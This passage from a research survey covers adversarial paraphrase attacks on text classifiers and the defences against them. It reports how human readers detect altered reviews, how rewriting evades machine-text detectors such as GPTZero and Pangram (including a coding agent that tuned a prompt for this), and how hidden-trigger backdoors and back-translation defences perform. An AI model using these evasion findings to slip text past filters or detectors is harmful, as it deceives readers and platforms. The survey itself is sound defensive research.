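| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

BAE and CLARE, like PAEG, take replacements from a language model, so the new words tend to fit the sentence even when they change its meaning. Readers therefore suspected these texts a little less often than TextFooler's, but labelled them only slightly better than chance. How natural a paraphrase looks doesn't show whether it has kept its label.

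Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that people would place 28% of altered reviews in a different class. People also mislabeled about 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points.

In reviews they suspected had been altered, people identified only 45% of the changed words. When they were told how many words had changed, they found 52%.

Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

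Grammar errors probably made readers more suspicious, although the paper reports the opposite. It says readers were more likely to suspect reviews without errors (73.0%) than reviews with them (44.6%). The survey asked whether the text *respected* grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and the analysis probably reversed the answers. That mistake would also explain two other odd results. BERTAttack had the fewest errors when people saw its texts alone but added the most when they saw the originals too, and CLARE showed the opposite pattern. People also seemed to find fewer errors as the attacks changed more words, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

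Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, used a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question. It ran from "very confident" that a person had written the text to "very confident" that a computer had altered it. They collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews, some unaltered and others altered by one of four attacks, three of which replace words and one of which introduces typing errors. Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, not a statistically significant difference from the unaltered ones.

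Comparing these ratings with the earlier studies requires deciding which ratings count as suspicion, and Tonni and colleagues tried two cut-offs. The other figures in this table come from yes-or-no questions. Those from Morris and colleagues are for TextFooler on film reviews.

| Study | Unaltered texts suspected | Altered texts suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 18.6% | 57.0% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 21.4% | 60.3% |
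| Tonni and colleagues, ratings of 4–5 | 17% | 27% |
| Tonni and colleagues, ratings of 2–5 | 61% | 71% |

Tonni and colleagues regard the second cut-off as closer to the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, since 71% is near 60.3%. But it also counts most of the genuine reviews as suspicious. With either cut-off, the difference between altered and unaltered texts is 10 points, compared with almost 40 in the older studies, so the studies do disagree.

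The design of the 2023 survey may explain part of this. It sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily altered reviews were probably more common than in normal attacks. It also asked about grammar and clarity first, which may have led people to look for faults. Neither point explains why Morris and colleagues' crowd workers, who judged reviews from the same collection, suspected 57% of TextFooler's texts, while only 21% got a 4 or 5 in the newer study.

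Individual judgements also varied widely in the newer study. The three people rating the same review all agreed in only 43 of 315 cases. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native speakers, disagreed about as much as the crowd workers did. Testers should therefore include unaltered texts and report how often people suspected those too.

### What strict limits cost

The table shows how TextFooler's attacks on BERT changed when Morris and colleagues gave it stricter word, sentence and grammar limits. They collected human ratings only for the three review datasets.

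| Texts | Meaning kept (1–5), usual limits | Meaning kept, strict limits | Success, usual limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Stricter limits lowered the attacks' success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points and made the altered texts harder to spot. Crowd workers could tell whether a Rotten Tomatoes review was real or altered 69.2% of the time under the usual limits and 58.8% under the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Even under the strict limits, altered Yelp reviews had an average rating for preserving meaning just below the researchers' standard of 4.

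Under the same strict limits, a more thorough search recovered little of the lost success. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, up from 10.6%, but it needed about 4,400 queries per review instead of 27.

Most of TextFooler's reported successes thus depended on replacements that the attack was meant to exclude. The same is probably true of other word-replacement attacks from that period that had similar limits and no careful human check. Their true success rates could still be higher than 5% to 15%, because strict limits also reject some good paraphrases.

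### Paraphrases written by language models

Most of the altered texts in these studies came from programs that replace words one at a time. These programs can produce clumsy phrases like "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which language models rarely do.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* provides the best recent evidence on whether rewording preserves meaning. People and language models reworded statements to fool a lie detector. A separate group of 349 people then read three-sentence summaries of the original statements and rated how realistically each statement, original or reworded, followed from its summary. Rewrites by Llama 3.3, an open model, were rated as highly as the originals. Human rewrites were rated lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293.

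After these exclusions, Llama made 90.6% of lies pass as true but only 4.2% of true statements pass as lies. People succeeded slightly more than half the time at both tasks. Llama was therefore a strong attacker only when the task suited its usual style.

This check on meaning is loose. One summary begins "We moved and got a new dog", and a rewrite could change most details of the move and still follow from it. The researchers had already excluded 52 of Llama's 330 attempts because at least one version was too short, and shortened texts are especially likely to have lost details. The raters also did not say whether they suspected that anyone had altered the statements.

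By contrast, earlier work by Mozes and colleagues, which the paper summarises, found that single-word replacements made by people remained valid more often than automatic ones. People may be better at choosing one suitable word, while language models may be better at rewriting a whole passage coherently.

Whether readers recognise a language model's paraphrase depends partly on their experience. In work that Wahle (2026) describes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, people trying to identify paraphrases by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were right only 53% of the time. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users detect machine-written articles accurately and robustly, in tests that included paraphrased articles. For machine text in general, rather than paraphrases, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*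 (2025) reports that 19 annotators distinguished it from human text with 87.6% accuracy across nine languages.

A reader who recognises a language model's style may still miss the attack and believe the message, because many people use these models to polish honest reviews and emails.

### Automatic filters

Grammar checkers are the simplest filters, and word-replacement attacks leave errors they can detect. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on 3,115 altered texts and their originals. It found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural word in the altered texts, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the originals. But many altered texts contain no error that a grammar checker can detect. In the 2023 survey, LanguageTool flagged only 17.7% of the altered texts.

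A filter can also use a language model to measure how probable the wording is. Merkhofer and colleagues compared such scores with their judges' choices of which version looked more altered. The best score that used only the edited text and its context matched the judges' choices 68% of the time. The best score that also used the original matched them 78% of the time, not far below the 84% of the time that a typical judge agreed with the group's consensus. A filter in ordinary use doesn't have the original, so it can't use the better method.

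However, similarity to the original doesn't always predict suspicion. Tonni and colleagues tested 11 similarity scores and found almost no correlation with their suspicion ratings (the strongest was −0.14). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the earlier judges chose between two versions of the same sentence, some of them badly garbled, while Tonni and colleagues' raters scored different sentences, most with only small changes.

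Other filters try to detect machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open one on 1,992 passages, including reviews, news and résumés. Pangram almost never missed machine-written text or flagged human text, and its miss rate stayed low after software rewrote the passages to look human. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were susceptible to such rewriting. Jabarian and Imas considered the open detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, unsuitable for high-stakes use.

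Any detector set to miss fewer machine-written texts will also wrongly flag more human-written ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a website that checks 100,000 genuine reviews will wrongly flag about 500 of them. Pangram was the only detector that kept its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% and still caught machine-written text accurately.

Other evaluations of rewritten text gave mixed results:

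- A RoBERTa detector still flagged 95% of machine-written texts after three rounds of rewriting by a language model, according to *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2025–2026).
- *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tested three open detectors on paraphrased text from small models. The probability that a detector ranked a random machine text above a random human one ranged from 76% to 97%.
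- In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), classifiers that separated human from machine-generated scientific ideas had an average F1 score of 64.5% after repeated paraphrasing. F1 combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

These figures use different measures and different texts, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But they show that a detection rate on unaltered machine text is a poor guide to performance on paraphrases. The method of rewriting also matters, as the *DetectRL-X* results showed.

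Most of these tests started with machine-written text. An adversarial paraphrase often starts with human writing, and a word-replacement attack may leave 80% or more of it unchanged. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which detectors based on statistical measures had an average F1 of only 0.46 on texts where people and machines had each contributed individual words.

A language model leaves uneven traces when it edits a whole human text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. None of the study's 14 general measures of style captured these habits. A detector that checks individual words can use them, but it will also flag honest writers who asked a model to improve their prose.

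### When stealth matters little

Some researchers reply that an attack doesn't need to go unnoticed. Hardly anyone who reads a reworded message has the original to compare it with. As Tonni and colleagues report, Yangyi Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that someone who wants to get an insult past a filter only needs to convey the insult, which the target will understand even if the wording is strange. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that somebody has altered it but don't care as long as the content is intact.

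The reply is right about readers who have the original text, but it doesn't apply to everyone who lacks it. A fake review has to persuade customers, and a phishing email has to look plausible to someone whose employer has told them to watch for awkward language. In both cases, a reader's suspicion can defeat the attack even if the text gets past the filter.

A victim who reads only the translation won't see clumsy wording in the source, but might become suspicious if the translation is garbled. Participants in the studies of suspicion described here judged the altered English text itself, so the results don't show how often people would notice a wrong translation that reads fluently.

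Developers testing their own systems don't need paraphrases to go unnoticed either. Real users make mistakes, so a strict grammar filter could remove useful test cases. All of these situations still require checking that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

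## Defending systems against adversarial paraphrases

A developer who finds valid adversarial paraphrases will usually try retraining first, because it requires no extra computation once the system is running. If that isn't enough, the developer can back-translate each input before the system processes it, or try to detect altered texts.

### Retraining on paraphrases

A developer can retrain a system after adding paraphrases, paired with the correct answers, to its training data. Four of the studies described earlier tested this. Gan and Ng (2019) also tested it on systems that answer questions about a paragraph, in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*. They reworded 56 questions by hand, using words that appeared near a wrong answer in the paragraph. One paragraph said that Doctor Who episodes had "been televised since 1963" and that the series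 moved to high definition in 2009. When "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

The table shows each system's failure rate on paraphrases and its accuracy on ordinary inputs, before and after retraining. Researchers chose the test paraphrases differently across studies, so the failure rates are comparable only within a row.

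| Study and test | Failures before | Failures after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, questions about images | 12.6% | 1.4% | 55.6% | 54.3% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Iyyer and colleagues, film reviews, syntax-controlled | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Iyyer and colleagues, film reviews, back-translated | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
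| Iyyer and colleagues, sentence pairs, syntax-controlled | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Iyyer and colleagues, sentence pairs, back-translated | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| Einolghozati and colleagues, assistant requests | 70.8% | 59.7% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| Gan and Ng, BERT on the 56 questions | 42.9% | 30.4% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, news, LSTM | 83.5% | 67.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
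| Lei and colleagues, news, convolutional | 64.6% | 60.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |

Retraining reduced performance only slightly on ordinary inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the largest drop, 1.3 points on the image questions, was no bigger than the normal variation between training runs.

The best results came from the narrowest test, in which Ribeiro and colleagues retrained systems on a set of search-and-replace rules and then tested them on the same rules. They used 4 rules for images and 16 for reviews, each accepted by at least 20 of their 26 reviewers. The image system's training data had no questions beginning with "Which", so the new examples filled an obvious gap. Retraining like this is a good way to fix a known fault, but the results don't show that the system will handle other rewordings. Iyyer and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because they used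 the same grammatical templates for retraining and testing.

Lei and colleagues' attack is a harder test because it can search for a different combination of changes in each text. They attacked a fifth of the training texts and added the results to the training data with the correct labels. The LSTM's accuracy under attack on news rose only from 16.5% to 32.7%. It rose by 19 points on emails, to about 50%, and by 17 points on Yelp reviews, to about 47%. In describing the experiment, they don't say whether they attacked the retrained classifiers afresh or reused texts altered before the retraining. If they reused them, the real improvement is probably smaller, because a new search could find new weaknesses.

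Gan and Ng's result is based on very few questions. After retraining, BERT answered 39 of the 56 correctly, up from 32. The other two systems improved from 17 to 22 and from 22 to 23.

### Does the protection carry over?

Einolghozati and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether retraining helps against paraphrases from another source. They retrained the assistant on requests that Facebook's system had back-translated through Spanish or Czech. They then tested it on back-translations through each language, on Czech back-translations from a different translator, and on paraphrases from a noisy autoencoder. The autoencoder converts a sentence into numbers, adds random noise to them, and turns the result into a variation of the sentence. The table shows accuracy on each test set.

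| Test paraphrases | Original system | Retrained on Spanish | Retrained on Czech | Five original systems combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Facebook | 21.4% | 41.5% | 32.0% | 23.7% |
| Czech, Facebook | 34.2% | 41.4% | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Czech, Nematus | 28.4% | 36.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% |
| Noisy autoencoder | 32.8% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

When the pivot language changed but the translator stayed the same, about half of the improvement remained. Hardly any improvement against the autoencoder's paraphrases could be attributed to retraining. The test contained only paraphrases that had changed the original system's output, so any newly trained system would probably do a little better just by making different mistakes. Combining five copies of the original system, each trained from a different random start, raised accuracy on this set to 35.4% without any paraphrases in the training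 data.

Einolghozati and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which penalises the system during training if it scores a request and its paraphrase differently. This is a poor trade for most developers, because adding the penalty to retraining on both languages raised average accuracy on the paraphrases from 40.3% to 41.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary requests from 86.4% to 83.6%.

### When a paraphrase has the wrong label

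Retraining on paraphrases can do harm if a paraphrase changes the meaning but keeps the original label. For example, if back-translation turns "Cancel the alarm" into "Pause the alarm" and the developer leaves the label as "cancel", the assistant learns to cancel alarms that people only want to pause.

Paraphrases from a successful attack are especially likely to have changed meaning. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 paraphrases, 100 have changed so much that a different label is now correct. The classifier gives the new label to 90 of these and mislabels 45 of the other 900. All 135 count as successful attacks, although the classifier is right about 90 of them. If the developer retrains on those 135 with the old labels, two-thirds of the new examples will be mislabeled, compared with 10% if the developer uses all 1,000.

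This damage can look like an improvement. An assistant that has learned to treat "pause" as "cancel" no longer changes its output when an attacker swaps the two words, so the attack's raw success rate falls. To catch this, a tester needs pairs of similar sentences that should get different answers.

The experiments don't show how many wrong labels a system can tolerate. Iyyer and colleagues got their worst retraining result with back-translated film reviews, and crowd workers had agreed with the original label for only 68.1% of the successful attacks of this kind, the lowest rate in the study. Wrong labels may have contributed, but the researchers attribute the result to the lack of variety in sentence structure, and no experiment separated the two explanations.

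Gan and Ng got better results with imperfect data. They added 25,000 automatically generated questions that nobody had checked. Raters judged only 78.1% of a sample that had passed a stricter similarity filter equivalent to the original questions, so many of the 25,000 were probably wrong. The systems still improved on the reworded questions and lost at most 1.5 points on ordinary ones. A developer with limited time should therefore check the paraphrases that changed the output first, and can be less strict with the rest.

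### Back-translating the input

An adversarial paraphrase often depends on a few exact words. Back-translating each input requires no retraining and will probably change some of those words, which may stop the attack from working.

Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested back-translation as a defense for a BERT classifier of film reviews. They ran six attacks and back-translated the altered reviews that fooled the classifier through Spanish, German and French. On average, at least one of the three languages undid the attack in just over 66% of cases.

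A defender who uses only one pivot language will get less than this. TextFooler was the attack that back-translation weakened most, yet about half of its altered reviews still fooled the classifier after a round trip through any single language. Using all three pivots doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose each corrects five out of ten reviews, but not the same five. Together they might correct seven, but the defender doesn't know the right labels and can't tell which pivot to trust when they disagree. A majority vote works only if at least two pivots undo the attack, which happened less often than at least one undoing it.

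Back-translation also becomes much less effective as a defence once attackers expect it. In tests by Bhandari and Chen, attacks designed with back-translation in mind regained 60% to 75% of their original success.

Their main results do not show what back-translation does to ordinary reviews. Gupta and Krishna measured this side effect in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), while testing back-translation against a different threat, hidden triggers. An attacker plants training examples that contain a rare token, and the classifier learns to give the attacker's chosen label whenever that token appears. Translating the text into French and back often removes the token.

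One version of the defense back-translated only the inputs, and another also back-translated the training data so that the classifier would learn from such text. The trigger success rate is the share of texts from other classes to which the classifier assigned the attacker's label.

| Texts | Measure | No defence | Inputs translated | Inputs and training data translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 95.3% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
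| Film reviews | Trigger success | 100% | 42.0% | 35.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Accuracy | 84.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| Sentence pairs | Trigger success | 100% | 22.4% | 11.3% |
| Emails | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| Emails | Trigger success | 99.9% | 22.1% | 19.4% |

Some of the remaining trigger successes are probably ordinary mistakes, because a classifier with 86.5% accuracy will sometimes give the attacker's label without any trigger. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. On emails, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.8%, which means seven times as many errors.

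Back-translating every input is hard to justify when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 film reviews are successful attacks, and back-translation corrects 50 of them. If accuracy on the other 9,900 falls by 8.8 points, as it did here, the defence also causes about 870 new errors. Corrections would equal new errors only if about 15% of all reviews were successful attacks. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two studies that used different translation models, and a developer may care far more about a missed attack than about an ordinary error. Translating the training data as well reduces the loss of accuracy, and so would applying the defence only to suspicious inputs.

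Neither study attacked a translation system. Back-translating the source before translating it would add two translation steps, each of which could lose or change some of the meaning, and the errors would be worst for languages that current systems handle badly.

### Detecting altered text

To apply a defence only to suspicious inputs, the developer must first detect them. One common approach uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Gupta and Krishna tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that raise a sentence's perplexity. On film reviews, it cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 28.3%, but it deleted so many useful words that accuracy fell from 95.3% to 59.5%, not much better than guessing.

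They also ranked the training sentences by perplexity. Only 3 of the 100 most improbable sentences contained the trigger, and finding 80% of the poisoned sentences would have required inspecting about 20,000 sentences. A rare token inserted into a sentence should be easier to spot than a fluent paraphrase, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to stop a careful attack without also rejecting text from many genuine users.

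A detector of machine-written text can help if the attacker uses a language model. However, three commercial detectors missed an average of 13% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author, compared with less than 1% of plain machine text, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

### Adapting a detector after release

Most detectors stay the same between updates, so an attacker can keep rewording a text until it passes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) proposes test-time adaptation, which retrains the detector on the texts that people submit to it, without needing labels. The method relies on a similarity between texts from the same model or rewording tool. They tend to resemble one another, so a large batch has a recognisable style even if a single text may pass as human.

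Let H be human writing, A ordinary AI writing, and h(A) AI writing that someone has reworded to avoid detection. The submitted texts are a mixture

U = λ_H · H + λ_A · A + λ_h · h(A)

in which the shares λ are unknown. The developer also has some texts that are known to be human. Training looks for the classifier that labels as little of U as possible "human", while still labelling all the known human texts correctly.

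Suppose 100 submitted texts include 40 by people, 40 by an ordinary AI system and 20 AI texts that someone has reworded. A detector that misses the reworded texts labels 60 as human, while one that catches them labels only 40. Training minimizes this number, so it favors the second detector. The number can fall below 40 only if the detector rejects human writing, and training includes known human texts to prevent that. In practice, the program alternates between estimating how many submitted texts are human and training the detector to treat the rest as AI.

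This works only if human and AI writing differ. On an equal mix of the two, no detector can be more accurate than

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.6, the best possible accuracy is 80%.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on scientific abstracts. They had a coding agent revise a rewriting prompt until the detector Pangram usually classified the output as human-written. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96.0% on ordinary AI abstracts to 27.0% on the reworded ones. The adapting detector caught 93.3%, even though it classified single sentences while Pangram classified whole abstracts.

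Comparing these two rates directly is unfair because the detectors had different false-alarm rates. Pangram's published accuracy figures imply that it flagged none of the human abstracts. After three rounds of attack and retraining, the adapting detector caught 99% of AI sentences, but its 94.4% accuracy on an equal mix of AI and human sentences implies that it also flagged about 10% of the human ones. A conventional detector built on the same small language model is a fairer comparison. It had about the same false-alarm rate in that round but caught only 49.2% of AI sentences. Adaptation clearly helped, but the adapting detector still flags too many human sentences to be used to reject people's messages automatically.

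Adaptation can also help when nobody is attacking. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of its abstracts as written or assisted by AI, though a new version in May detected far more. Pangram had reported 99.5% detection for GPT-5.4, and Ren and colleagues could not establish why the figures differed. Human writing changes too. A conventional detector trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from that year and 26.6% of those from 2020. An adapting detector's rate stayed at about 10%, but this detector started from known AI texts instead of known human ones, which made it worse at catching AI writing.

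Training takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The detector needs a batch of similar texts before it can adapt, so the first messages from a new attack may get through. An attacker who sends a single message in an unusual style may never be caught. In the attack experiments, three-quarters of the unlabelled sentences came from AI, probably a higher share than many services receive, although fairly small amounts of reworded text were enough. Ren and colleagues also warn that an attacker might submit texts designed to mislead the retraining.

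For adversarial paraphrases, the largest gap in these experiments is the lack of texts written partly by people and partly by AI, such as a human review altered by a word-replacement attack. A spam filter could use the same idea, with known legitimate emails in place of known human texts, but the experiments don't show how well that would work. Detectors can only flag suspicious texts, and can't supply the correct label or translation.

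### What to report

Someone who claims that a system resists adversarial paraphrases, or that a defence works, should report enough for others to check the claim:

- **The system.** Give the version and date of the test. If the output varies from run to run, report how much it varies on unaltered inputs.
- **The attack.** Give the permitted changes, similarity cut-offs, search method and maximum number of queries per text. State whether the attacker could see internal values, scores or only outputs, and which version of the code produced the results.
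- **Raw and valid success.** Report both rates, using only inputs that the system handles correctly. Give the raters' exact question and their verdicts on some unaltered texts.
- **The number of texts.** If 24% of 500 texts are valid successes, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 50 texts, it is about 12.
- **The cost of the defence.** Report accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after, and the share of genuine texts that any filter flags.
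- **A new attack on the defended system.** Do not just reuse the paraphrases that fooled the old one. Include an attacker who knows about the defence, and paraphrases from a source that the developer did not use for retraining.
- **Changes that should matter.** Include pairs such as "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm", to check that the system still tells them apart.
- **For translation, both sides of the attack.** Report how far the source and the translation each changed, and have someone who knows both languages compare the new translation with the new source.
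- **The texts themselves.** Publish the originals, paraphrases and outputs, including the failed attempts, unless they would help someone attack a system that is still in use.
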